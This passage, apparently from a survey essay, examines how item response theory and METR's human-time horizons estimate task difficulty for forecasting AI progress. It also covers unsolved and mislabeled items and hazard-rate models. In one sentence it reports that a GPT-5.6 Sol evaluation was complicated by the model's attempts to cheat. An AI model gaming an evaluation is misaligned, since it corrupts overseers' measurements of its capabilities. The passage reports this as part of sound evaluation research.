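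Zhou and colleagues compared PSN-IRT with four conventional ways of fitting the same formula to results from 12 models. PSN-IRT predicted 80% of hidden cells correctly, against 71% to 72% for the others. Conventional fitting was hard here because it meant estimating four parameters per item from about seven results. PSN-IRT also ranked the models identically on two halves of the test data, but with three of the conventional fits the order of only one pair out of 66 changed between halves, which is hardly a meaningful difference. Filling in hidden cells is also the easiest kind of prediction, so a good score on it does not establish that the difficulty estimates are right.

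### Few models, many items, clustered abilities

Testing which method recovers the right difficulties requires simulated data, where the researcher sets the true values, because nobody knows the true values in real data. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, ran the largest test of this kind on AI benchmarks, covering 18,000 conditions. They took realistic item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, generated artificial response matrices under three IRT models, and fitted them with all four methods: marginal maximum likelihood, MCMC, variational inference and a pseudo-Siamese neural estimator.

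Jiang and colleagues found that classical methods can become infeasible on large benchmarks. Scalable methods can give unreliable item parameters and model rankings when there are few models or when their abilities do not follow a bell curve. This is a problem for forecasting because agent benchmarks tend to have few test-takers, many of them of similar ability. The study also examined predicted performance, but its main warning concerns item parameters and rankings.

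Difficulty is harder to estimate when the models' abilities are clustered. Suppose ten weak models have abilities near −1 and ten strong ones have abilities near 2. If all the weak models fail an item and all the strong ones solve it, its difficulty must lie somewhere in between, but we can't tell where from the results. Nor can we tell which of two items with this pattern is harder. Running the same models again would help a little by revealing occasional successes and failures, but adding a few models of middling ability would help much more.

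The number of models also limits precision. In simulations with 100 items and up to 1,000 test-takers, Takayama and Shimizu found that errors in the item parameters shrink roughly with the square root of the number of test-takers. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many models, and 1,000 models give errors about nine times smaller than 12 would. A small set of models can still show large differences in difficulty, but it usually can't reliably rank tasks of similar difficulty.

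### Items that every model fails

Even a perfect fitting method and a large pool of models would leave one problem unsolved. Take the Rasch model, and suppose the abilities θ₁, θ₂, … of the models are already known. If every model fails an item, the log of the probability of those failures at difficulty b is

ℓ(b) = −Σ ln(1 + e^(θⱼ − b)),

where the sum runs over the models. Raising b makes each term smaller, so the fit always improves. It never reaches a best value, and the maximum-likelihood difficulty is infinite. The same holds for every unsolved item, whether AI will solve it next month or in twenty years.

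Fitting programs nevertheless print a finite number, because a prior or a limit on the allowed values stops b from growing. With a bell-curve prior centred on 0 with standard deviation s, the most probable difficulty satisfies

b/s² = Σ σ(θⱼ − b).

Nothing in this equation depends on the item. All items that the same models have failed get the same difficulty, and the analyst's choice of s determines what it is. Suppose four models have abilities of −1, 0, 1 and 2:

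| Standard deviation of the prior | Difficulty of an unsolved item | Implied chance that the best model solves it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | about 65% |
| 2 | 2.56 | 36% |
| 5 | 4.15 | 10% |

With the narrowest prior, the fit places the item below the best model's ability and gives that model about a 65% chance of solving it, even though it failed. With the widest prior, the fit places the item far above that model's ability. A forecast of when the best model will reach 50% on this item would therefore depend almost entirely on s.

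The prior keeps unsolved items above those that some model has solved, as long as every model has tried every item. When the matrix has gaps, unsolved items can differ in estimated difficulty, but only because different models tried them. An unsolved item that only weak models have tried will rank below one that strong models have also failed. This ordering is a reasonable guess, but it could vanish once the strong models attempt the first item.

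Fluid Benchmarking ran into this limit with its unsolved items. An analyst could break the ties by giving each item its own prior, but the information for that prior has to come from outside the response matrix, for example from the task's text or the time a skilled person needs to complete it.

### Partial credit, repeated attempts and dropping items

Partial credit recovers some information from failures. If one program passes nine of ten tests and another passes one, marking both as failures hides a difference that may matter. *Toward a Unified Framework for Data-Efficient Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that IRT methods for language models typically accept only right-or-wrong results, and proposes a framework that also handles continuous scores. But partial credit measures progress so far, so it ranks unsolved tasks well only if the remaining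 part is no harder than the part already done. For example, an agent may complete nine routine steps quickly and then stay stuck on the tenth for years.

On multiple-choice questions, the probability that a model assigns to the correct option can serve as partial credit. A model that assigns 30% to the right answer and 40% to a wrong one has failed, but it is closer than a model that assigns 2% to the right answer. Takayama and Shimizu's 2PL fit combines these probabilities with ordinary right-or-wrong results. In their simulations, which began with 100 test-takers who had only right-or-wrong results, adding 50 with probabilities improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 without them. But Takayama and Shimizu chose how much noise the simulated probabilities contained, so the gain on real data could be smaller.

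The method also doesn't work for the tasks that matter most here. Some developers do not release the probabilities, models that reason before answering have no simple probability to read off, and open-ended tasks have no fixed list of options. Mixing probabilities with accuracy data also causes problems. For 22 models that appeared in two public collections of MMLU results, Takayama and Shimizu found that the average probability on the correct option in one collection was systematically lower than accuracy in the other, so ability estimates shifted depending on which kind of data was used.

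Repeated attempts can be used on any task that a computer can score. If the best AI solves an item in 3 of 32 attempts, the item's estimated difficulty in the Rasch model is about 2.3 units above the AI's ability. If the AI fails all 32 attempts, its true success rate is probably below 9%, which gives only a lower limit on the difficulty, also about 2.3 units above its ability. A hundred failures would raise this limit to about 3.5 units. Repetition thus leaves the unsolved items tied at a higher minimum difficulty, but it identifies those that the AI can solve occasionally. Epoch AI's retries of ten unsolved FrontierMath problems, described earlier, found none of these.

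The limits in this example assume that the attempts are independent and that the Rasch model holds. If slopes differ between tasks, an order based on rare successes may not match the order at 50% success. On multiple-choice questions, a rare success may also be a lucky guess.

Many analysts drop the items on which all models agree. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 items, or 8% of their data, because every generative model gave the same answer. Most of these were items that every model got right. Dropping such items is sensible for comparing models, but it doesn't help a forecaster, because it removes the unsolved tasks the forecast is about. For forecasting, it is better to keep the unsolved items as a tied group at the top of the difficulty order, with a lower limit on their difficulty and no claim about the order within the group.

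### When the hardest items look easy

Zhou and colleagues found what looks like the opposite problem when they applied PSN-IRT to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. Item difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0, while top models such as DeepSeek-V3 had abilities well above 3.0. They concluded that even the hardest questions were far below the level of the best models.

This conclusion is sound for the easier benchmarks. High-performing models readily solve many items in ARC-C (grade-school science questions), HellaSwag and MMLU, so there is little left to forecast. But the result is puzzling for the harder benchmarks. In a Rasch model, a gap of two units would give an AI model an 88% chance of success, but strong models still failed many questions in TheoremQA (university-level problems that require theorems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

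The 4PL formula may explain the puzzle. When strong models fail an item, the fit can raise the difficulty b or lower the ceiling d, the highest success rate that any model can reach. The three benchmarks with the highest average difficulty in the study, TheoremQA, Chinese SimpleQA (short factual questions in Chinese) and GPQA Diamond, also have the three lowest average ceilings. The fit may therefore have attributed some of their real difficulty to d, in which case b understates how hard they are. Zhou and colleagues interpret low ceilings mainly as a sign of vague or flawed questions. Land and Bikel list that explanation too, but add that the item may be too hard for even the best models tested.

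Zhou and colleagues could hardly distinguish these explanations with their data, because they had to estimate four parameters for each item from 12 results, eight from strong models and four from much weaker ones. When they refitted PSN-IRT on random subsets of the items, the new difficulty estimates correlated with the original ones at between 0.74 and 0.95. The estimates were fairly stable, but the fitting could still have attributed failures to the wrong parameter.

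A model without a ceiling can fit the same failures only through difficulty and discrimination. Sharma and colleagues fitted the 2PL model, which has no ceiling, to their part of Humanity's Last Exam, where average accuracy was 17%, and obtained difficulties of up to 5.67. The two scales are separate and the exam is harder, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, a low difficulty in a 4PL fit does not mean that AI will soon solve the item. A forecaster also needs to check that the item's ceiling is above the success rate being forecast.

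### How repeatable the estimates are

With enough models, difficulty estimates can be highly repeatable. Paquin and Jain randomly split 1,000 openly available models, each with results on all 14,042 MMLU questions, into two groups of 500 and fitted a 2PL model to each group's results. The two sets of difficulty estimates had a correlation of 0.992.

Given the spread of the difficulties, this correlation implies a typical error of about 0.2 units in each half. Two questions a tenth of a unit apart would often swap order between halves, but two questions half a unit apart usually would not. This error is an average over the whole test. Difficulties ran up to 7.12, but the most able model had an ability of only 3.14, so the highest difficulty estimates come from extending curves far beyond the ability of any model in the data.

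Such extreme values can come from flat curves. A 2PL program commonly estimates an intercept and a slope for each item, then divides the intercept by the slope to get the difficulty. When the slope is close to zero, a tiny error in the slope greatly changes the difficulty. Takayama and Shimizu found slopes of exactly zero for 121 of the 270 high-school mathematics questions in MMLU. For those questions, the fitted chance of success did not rise with general ability, so a difficulty value has no useful meaning.

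The two halves were also less independent than one might expect from the number of models. Paquin and Jain report that their 1,000 leaderboard entries contained 869 distinct models, which came from only 50 combinations of model family and size. A random split therefore puts closely related models in both halves. If one family does unusually badly on a question, the question will look hard in both.

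Sun and colleagues removed one model at a time from their pool of 12, refitted, and concluded that this far smaller pool was enough for stable difficulties. The conclusion does not extend to their agent benchmarks, which used different pools. With up to 32 attempts per item, each model's success rate is fairly precise. But each refit kept 11 of the 12 models, so the test shows that no single model dominates the result without showing that a different 12 would produce the same order. A stronger test would fit two separate groups of 12 and compare the results, as Paquin and Jain did with their groups of 500.

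All these tests resample models from one population, but a forecast is about models outside it. Next year's models may have new training methods or tools that make some items much easier and leave others unchanged. A correlation of 0.992 between two halves of one leaderboard doesn't rule this out, because neither half includes the new models. Testing whether the order of difficulty holds across generations requires estimating difficulties from older models and comparing them with the results of newer ones.

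### Broken items that look hard

An item with a wrong answer key looks hard, because a model that answers correctly gets no credit. Land and Bikel give an example from a benchmark that asks which of two answers is better. For a question about business etiquette in Japan, the answer marked as better claimed that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings. In a 2PL or 3PL fit, strong models' failures on such an item have to show up as high difficulty or low discrimination.

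Mistakes like this may be common enough to distort the hard end of a ranking. Paquin and Jain cite an estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's labels, about 900, are wrong. If models failed most of the mislabeled questions, those questions could make up more than half of the hardest tenth of the benchmark.

Land and Bikel look for wrong labels by fitting the 4PL curve to each item twice, once with the ceiling at 1, so that a sufficiently able model always agrees with the answer key, and once with the ceiling at 0, so that it never does. If the second curve fits better, agreement with the key falls as ability rises, and the item is suspect. The test flagged 874 of 19,164 items from seven benchmarks. Excluding questions with no single best answer, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had wrong labels. Of all 874 flagged items, 81% had a wrong label or no single best answer, compared with 3% of unflagged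 items.

These success rates need some caution because GPT-5.4 decided which labels were wrong by combining the judgments of several strong models, so the figures partly measure agreement between AI models. A much simpler signal did nearly as well. When Land and Bikel ranked items by how many of the ten best models disagreed with the key, 91.5% of the top 200 had wrong labels. Ranking by low discrimination in a plain 2PL fit gave 72.5%. The strongest models' disagreement with the key is evidently the main clue, and a benchmark's maintainers can look for it without fitting an IRT model.

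The method works when weak models agree with the answer key more often than strong ones do. It cannot help with an open-ended task that every model fails, because the task could be very difficult or impossible to pass, and the failures fit both explanations equally well. Programming benchmarks are exposed to this problem because they score a solution by running tests. If a test rejects correct repairs, the task produces the same zeros as one that is beyond current AI, and testing more models or allowing more attempts will not distinguish the two. OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified brought attention to broken items in programming benchmarks.

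A model can also appear to solve a broken item. One reward model (a model trained to score other models' answers) agreed with 78% of the labels that Land and Bikel's method identified as wrong, while its peers agreed with 38%. Land and Bikel suggest that it may have seen the benchmark's questions in training or been tuned too closely to that kind of test. In a response matrix, this agreement would make the faulty items look easier and the model more able. Before ranking a benchmark's unsolved items, someone therefore has to read them and confirm that a correct solution would pass.

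## Predicting success from how long a task takes a person

Tasks that no AI model has solved are tied in a response matrix, but they can be ranked by how long they take people, provided that models fail longer tasks more often. METR, a research nonprofit, used this idea to build the best-known predictor of AI success. Its researchers time people on software tasks, run AI models on the same tasks, and fit a curve that shows how a model's chance of success falls as human time rises.

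### Timing the people

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks from three sets:

| Task set | Tasks | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (software atomic actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the file most likely to contain a password |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Write a script that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes) |
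| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Turn a small language model into a good chatbot |

For HCAST and RE-Bench, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. These professionals knew the field but had not seen the task. On HCAST they worked in the same computing environment as the AI agents and earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks in a special web app, because the usual setup adds seconds of overhead, too much for a task that takes two seconds.

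A scoring program checks whether an attempt succeeds. If the program gives a graded score, the attempt succeeds when it reaches a target set for that task. On RE-Bench everyone gets eight hours, so all seven tasks count as eight-hour tasks. An AI model succeeds on one of them if it reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

For the other timed tasks, human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. For two attempts, this is the square root of the product of their times. If one person needs 30 minutes and another two hours, the geometric mean is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average is 75. Kwa and colleagues preferred the geometric mean because a few very slow attempts distort it less and it predicted AI success better.

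Counting only successes probably makes long tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who finish are likely to be the faster ones. People succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench, and on the longer tasks they often failed more than half the time. Kwa and colleagues left out the failures because many had causes that do not apply to AI models, such as boredom or a pay scheme that rewarded giving up early. When they applied the same analysis to people as to the AI models, people succeeded half the time on tasks of about 1.5 hours, a figure they consider artificially low, even though METR paid people for up to eight hours per task.

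In a sample of recordings, people doing 5-to-15-minute tasks spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead has little to do with how hard the task is, and may be one reason human time is a poor guide to AI difficulty for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes.

METR's current suite has 228 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the typical number of human attempts at about four per task. METR had no valid timing for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead. In its notes on the January 2026 update, METR (2026) reports that people had been timed on only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more. Human times are therefore mostly estimates for the tasks that AI models are least likely to have solved.

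Human time also depends heavily on who does the task. Kwa and colleagues gave a few real issues from METR's own code to both the people who maintain that code and outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. AI success rates were roughly in line with what the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. So a "two-hour task" in METR's sense takes a capable newcomer two hours, but someone who knows the project might finish it in 20 minutes.

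### From human time to a chance of success

METR's formula for the chance that an AI model completes a task is

P = σ(β(log h − log t)).

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the AI model's 50% time horizon, the human time for tasks it completes half the time. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With base-2 logarithms, log h − log t is the number of doublings between the task's length and the horizon. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the average β on the original tasks is roughly 0.6 per doubling.

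Suppose an AI model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and β = 0.6. A 30-minute task is one doubling below the horizon, so the chance of success is σ(0.6), or 65%. A two-hour task is one doubling above it, and the chance is 35%. The 80% horizon is d doublings below the 50% horizon, where σ(0.6d) = 0.8. This gives d = (ln 4)/0.6 ≈ 2.3, and 60 minutes halved 2.3 times is about 12 minutes. The model therefore has at least an 80% chance of success only on tasks of about 12 minutes or less. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real data, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

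With a flatter slope, the horizon means little. At β = 0.25, a model with the same 60-minute horizon would have an 80% horizon of just over a minute, and a task's length would hardly help predict whether the model succeeds. METR excludes a benchmark from its main comparison across domains if more than half of the AI models have slopes below 0.25.

The formula closely resembles the 2PL model, P = σ(a(θ − b)), with log h as the ability θ and log t as the difficulty b. But IRT estimates b from the successes and failures of AI models, whereas METR sets it from how long the task takes a person, before any AI model has tried it. METR also estimates one slope for each AI model instead of one for each task.

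Measuring difficulty by how long a task takes a person gives a definite value even to tasks that no AI model has solved. That value does not depend on a prior or on which models are in the pool. The unit is also a familiar one, time, so people who have never seen the tasks can understand a horizon of two hours.

The drawback of METR's formula is that AI results can't correct its difficulty estimate for an individual task. If a 20-minute task defeats AI models that routinely solve four-hour ones, an IRT fit will raise the task's difficulty, but its difficulty under METR's formula will stay low. Any error in the timing also becomes an error in the difficulty.

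The formula also assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every AI model, which the 2PL model doesn't guarantee. Because each AI model has a single slope for all tasks, its predicted chance of success is always higher on a shorter task than on a longer one. The curves of two AI models can still cross, so the one with the flatter slope may have a longer 50% horizon but a shorter 80% horizon.

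### How well length predicted success in 2025

Kwa and colleagues tested whether the time a task takes a person predicts AI success. They ran 16 AI models released between 2019 and 2025, usually about eight times on each task, and compared each task's average success rate with the logarithm of the human time. A straight line accounted for about four fifths of the variation in success rates (they report an R² of 0.83 in a chart and about 0.80 in the text).

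This relationship is strong, but the wide range of task lengths inflates it. The longest task takes a person about 100,000 times as long as the shortest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved virtually all the SWAA tasks, 58% of HCAST and 4% of RE-Bench, and differences that large produce a high correlation even if human time orders the tasks within each set poorly. Kwa and colleagues note a jump in success rates between the SWAA tasks and the longer ones. A forecaster usually wants to compare tasks much closer in length, such as a six-hour task and a ten-hour one, and the overall correlation is weak evidence that human time can predict which of those AI is more likely to solve.

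Tasks with the same human time varied widely in how hard they were for AI models. Across tasks, the success rates of two AI models had an average correlation of about 0.7. Kwa and colleagues also measured how far each success rate deviated from what the task's length predicted, and these deviations had a correlation of 0.38. Tasks that were unexpectedly hard for one AI model thus tended to be unexpectedly hard for others. Something other than length makes these tasks hard, and a response matrix can capture it.

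### Messy tasks

One candidate is what Kwa and colleagues call messiness. They listed 16 features that are common in real work and that they expected to make tasks harder for AI models, including unclear scoring, no way to check an answer, an environment that changes by itself, and mistakes that cannot be undone. They gave each HCAST and RE-Bench task one point for each feature. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

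AI models did worse on the messier HCAST tasks than length alone would predict. Each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower, and messiness accounted for a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained. If this relationship held generally, two eight-hour tasks could differ greatly in difficulty because only one has a clean test to pass.

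The exact size of the effect is uncertain. Kwa and colleagues chose the features partly because they seemed to make tasks harder for the AI models of the time, and the researchers warn that corrections for messiness may work less well for much older or newer models. Messier tasks also tend to be longer, which makes the effects of messiness and length harder to separate. And making a task messier does not always make it harder for AI. In one experiment, the researchers gave meaningless names to the files in a search task and removed the target report's name from the instructions. The human time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 also rose, from 34% to 50%. The original instructions had used a slightly wrong name for the report, and o1 often searched for that name, found nothing and guessed.

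Messiness did not seem to slow progress. On tasks of less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half. But this comparison is weak evidence about the messiest real work, because the tasks covered only the lower half of the possible messiness scale. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses newer data from OpenAI and Google on how people inside those companies use AI. It argues that METR's horizons greatly overstate the length of research tasks AI can handle in practice, and that the gap is widening. Both findings can be true if METR's tasks mostly lack the difficulties that matter in practice.

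### Current horizons and the limits of the suite

The best AI model in the 2025 paper, o3, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. When METR moved to the current suite in January 2026, it published these values:

| AI model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
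| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |

The choice of tasks affects these numbers considerably. GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on the new suite than on the old one, while the horizon of GPT-4's November 2023 version was 57% shorter. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. It also corrected a mistake in the fitting in March 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took its values from METR's data file in October 2026, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4.9 hours.

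To estimate an AI model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks near that length that the model sometimes fails, and its suite has few of these for newer models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the suite as "nearly saturated". METR's online tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a warning since 8 May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The same update added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

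Later evaluations relied less on a single horizon. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the suite, but the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. For Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) based its capability testing on five tasks, one of them a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe capabilities in the full title as "getting harder to measure". The horizon remains a useful summary of how AI models did on tasks of up to several hours, but it is much less useful for tasks that take a person days, which are the ones now in question.

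### Why longer tasks might be harder

Length itself may cause failure if a task has many steps that all have to go right. An AI model that makes a mistake it fails to repair on 1% of steps will get through 10 steps 90% of the time, but through 69 steps only half the time. In samples of failed runs, Kwa and colleagues found that a late-2023 version of GPT-4 had got stuck repeating a failed action in 12 of 31, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. An AI model that recovers from mistakes better can finish longer tasks, even if it makes just as many mistakes.

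Longer tasks may also be harder in other ways. A task may take a person eight hours because it requires an unusual skill, a plan that stays consistent over many decisions, or a long search for an idea. METR's definition of a task makes such cases more common among long tasks, because it excludes work that people could easily split up. For example, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks.

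### A half-life for AI models

The philosopher Toby Ord turned the first explanation into a precise hypothesis in 2025. His idea was that an AI model runs a constant risk of failure for every minute that a person would need for the task. Statisticians call this risk the hazard. If it is constant, each AI model has a half-life, like a radioactive substance, and the chance of success is

P = 2^(−t/h),

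where h is again the 50% time horizon. With a half-life of 60 minutes, the chance is 50% on a one-hour task, 25% on a two-hour task and 12.5% on a three-hour task. The 80% horizon is 60 × log₂(1/0.8), or about 19 minutes. METR's curve with β = 0.6 gives rather different predictions from the same 60-minute horizon:

| Human time of the task | METR's curve | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% | 87% |
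| 19 minutes | 73% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% | 25% |
| 4 hours | 23% | 6% |
| 8 hours | 14% | 0.4% |

The gap between the two predictions matters most for early successes on long tasks. Under METR's curve, this AI model would complete about one in seven attempts at eight-hour tasks, while under a constant hazard rate it would almost never succeed.

Ord's hypothesis initially seemed to fit the 2025 data well. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), other analysts then fitted the more flexible Weibull curve, whose shape parameter is 1 when the hazard is constant and below 1 when it falls. One of them, Fergus Hamilton, estimated values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI models and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026 Ord withdrew his hypothesis and concluded that hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". On this view, an AI model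 that has survived the first hour of a task is less likely to fail in the second hour than it was in the first.

### Risk within a task or differences between tasks

Zhao objects that a horizon curve cannot show this, because it mixes how risk changes during a task with how tasks of the same length differ. Suppose, for example, that half of the tasks at every length are easy for an AI model, with a half-life of four hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes. The risk is constant within every task.

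| Human time | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 84% | 6% | 45% |
| 2 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% |

If all tasks had the same constant hazard, an average success rate of 45% at one hour would imply about 20% at two hours (45% of 45%). The actual figure is 36%. The risk of failure appears to fall in the second hour, but only because the average mixes easy and hard tasks. The AI model already fails nearly all the hard tasks at one hour, so almost all its successes at both lengths come from the easy ones. Ord himself mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

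Zhao proves that the problem is general. If the 80% horizon on METR's curve is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, tasks with constant hazards that differ from task to task could produce the entire curve. The worked example above, with horizons of 12 and 60 minutes, meets this condition. If the 80% horizon is strictly less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, hazards that rise or fall within each task can also produce exactly the same curve, so measuring the curve more precisely would not distinguish between the two explanations.

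Running an AI model twice on the same task can help show whether its risk of failure changes as the task goes on. If the hazard, meaning the risk of failure at each moment, is constant within each task, then succeeding twice on a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once on a two-hour task, because both require working for two hours without failing. In the invented example, the chance is 36% either way. If the risk falls during a task, two successes on the one-hour task are less likely than one success on the two-hour task, because the second hour of the long task is safer than the first, and if the risk rises, they are more likely.

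Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no evidence that risk falls during a task, and some evidence that it rises for the five strongest AI models in the older data. In the newer data, nine of the ten strongest AI models showed rising risk when Zhao used all tasks, but none did when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The apparent rise may therefore come partly from the expert estimates used for the other tasks, or from differences between those tasks and the measured ones.

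The test also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a long task behaves like a short one that continues. Neither assumption can be checked with these data. If long tasks contain harder steps, that added difficulty could make risk seem to rise with time. The positive finding needs independent confirmation, because Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint and Zhao says that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation. The negative point, that the curve alone cannot show how risk changes within a task, is much more secure because it follows from standard results in survival analysis. Settling the question would require testing AI models repeatedly on the same task cut off at several lengths.

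For ranking tasks, the differences between tasks of equal length are the more pressing problem, and they are large in METR's data. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on each of these tasks, six runs would have agreed on only about 3% of them. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern more widely. An AI model's repeated runs on a task all agreed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if human time alone had determined the chance of success. A two-hour horizon therefore mostly means that an AI model can do some two-hour tasks and not others, and we can't tell which ones from human time.

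## How closely human time matches the difficulty models show

To test how closely human time matches difficulty for AI models, researchers estimate each task's difficulty from AI results alone and compare it with how long the task takes a person. METR's formula can't test this because it uses human time as the difficulty. On METR's software tasks, the two measures agree well across tasks of very different lengths but poorly among tasks of similar length. In some other kinds of work, long tasks are hardly more difficult for AI models than short ones.

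### From difficulty to human time

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, made this comparison on METR's original 170 tasks. They combined METR's results with results from four other benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions), GDPval (tasks from 44 occupations) and Cybench (cybersecurity challenges). The combined response matrix had entries in 51% of its cells. They fitted the 2PL model to the whole matrix without using any human times, and then fitted a straight line to METR's tasks:

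log t = slope × b + intercept,

where t is the human time and b the difficulty. The line accounted for 81% of the variation in log human time (R² = 0.81). Each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the human time by 2.26.

To convert a ratio of human times into units of difficulty, we divide its logarithm by the logarithm of 2.26. A tenfold increase in human time corresponds to about 2.8 units (2.303/0.815), and a doubling corresponds to 0.85 units.

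This conversion predicts human time from difficulty. A forecaster has to predict difficulty from human time, which needs a slightly different line because an imperfect predictor pulls predictions towards the average. If one task takes humans ten times as long as another, its expected difficulty is about 2.3 units higher (0.81 × 2.8).

The scatter around the line matters more. The wide range of task lengths inflates this R², as it did METR's own correlation. A more useful number is the chance that the longer of two tasks is also the harder one for AI. We can estimate it roughly from the R² by assuming that task lengths fill METR's range evenly on a logarithmic scale and that the errors follow a bell curve:

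| Ratio of human times | Chance that the longer task is harder for AI |
|---|---|
| 10 hours against 6 hours | 59% |
| 2 to 1 | 62% |
| 10 to 1 | 84% |
| 100 to 1 | 98% |

For a six-hour and a ten-hour task, human time is therefore only a little better than a coin toss.

The line is also least certain for long tasks. Only 14 of the AI models in the matrix had attempted METR's tasks, and the newest of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, failed almost all of the eight-hour ones. With so few successes, the estimated difficulty of a long task depends heavily on the prior.

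### Two trends over time do not establish the line

Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a straight line. Ability θ is on a logarithmic scale, so if AI capability grows exponentially, θ rises by the same amount every year. METR found that the 50% time horizon also grows exponentially, so its logarithm rises by a constant amount each year too, and θ is a linear function of it. Since difficulty is on the same scale as ability, Liu and colleagues conclude that a task's difficulty is a linear function of its log human time.

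The conclusion does not follow, because both trends describe AI models, not individual tasks. Suppose tasks of every length ranged from trivial to impossible for AI, and average difficulty rose only slowly with length. Abilities and horizons could still both follow their trends, but human time would be nearly useless for ranking any two tasks. Any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same years have logarithms that rise together, so spending on data centres would pass the same test.

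The argument also assumes that ability, θ, rises steadily over time, which would have to be checked against the fitted values. The evidence for a log-linear relation therefore comes from the regression on METR's tasks and from tests on other tasks.

### Tests on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench

One test used the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which human annotators had sorted into four time bands: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and over four hours. Liu and colleagues inferred a human time for each task from its estimated difficulty. These times rose from band to band and matched the bands much better than times inferred from plain success rates or estimated directly by Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2.

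The agreement on order is good evidence that software tasks that take humans longer are also harder for AI. The agreement in minutes is harder to interpret because the two sets of times assume different engineers. As METR notes, the SWE-bench annotators estimated the time for an engineer who knows the codebase, whereas METR timed newcomers, who can take several times as long. Times calibrated on METR's newcomers should therefore probably have come out well above the annotators' estimates.

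The way the two benchmarks are linked may explain the close match. Only six AI models had results on both METR's tasks and SWE-bench, so those six largely determine where one benchmark sits relative to the other on the difficulty scale. If they had better scaffolds on SWE-bench than on METR's tasks, all SWE-bench tasks would look too easy. Liu and colleagues checked whether missing data made the estimates unstable by deleting half of the observed entries at random. The new difficulties had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the originals. But the data is missing in blocks, because most rows are coding systems that never attempted a METR task. Random deletion does not test how well six shared models can link the two benchmarks.

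On Cybench, the only direct link was one version of GPT-4o, with indirect connections through other benchmarks. The human times there are first-solve times, meaning how long the first successful solution took in the original competition. The inferred times had an R² of 0.45 with the recorded ones, and 92.3% of them were between half and twice the recorded time. The second figure may look so much better than the first because most of the tasks took people similar amounts of time. If the errors and the times both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, guessing the average time for every task would have put about 80% within a factor of two.

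Liu and colleagues left out the Cybench tasks that no AI model had solved, because their difficulty estimates are unreliable. This was sensible, but it means the test does not cover the tasks a forecaster wants to rank. The method is meant to estimate human times for benchmarks where nobody has measured them and to track progress in those units, which does not require covering the unsolved tasks. It gives a doubling time for the horizon of about six months.

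On MLE-bench, the inferred times were short for making a valid submission to a competition and much longer, mostly 4 to 64 hours, for winning a medal. This result is only weak support, because any agent that wins a medal has also made a valid submission, so winning a medal had to come out as at least as hard.

### Letting the line bend

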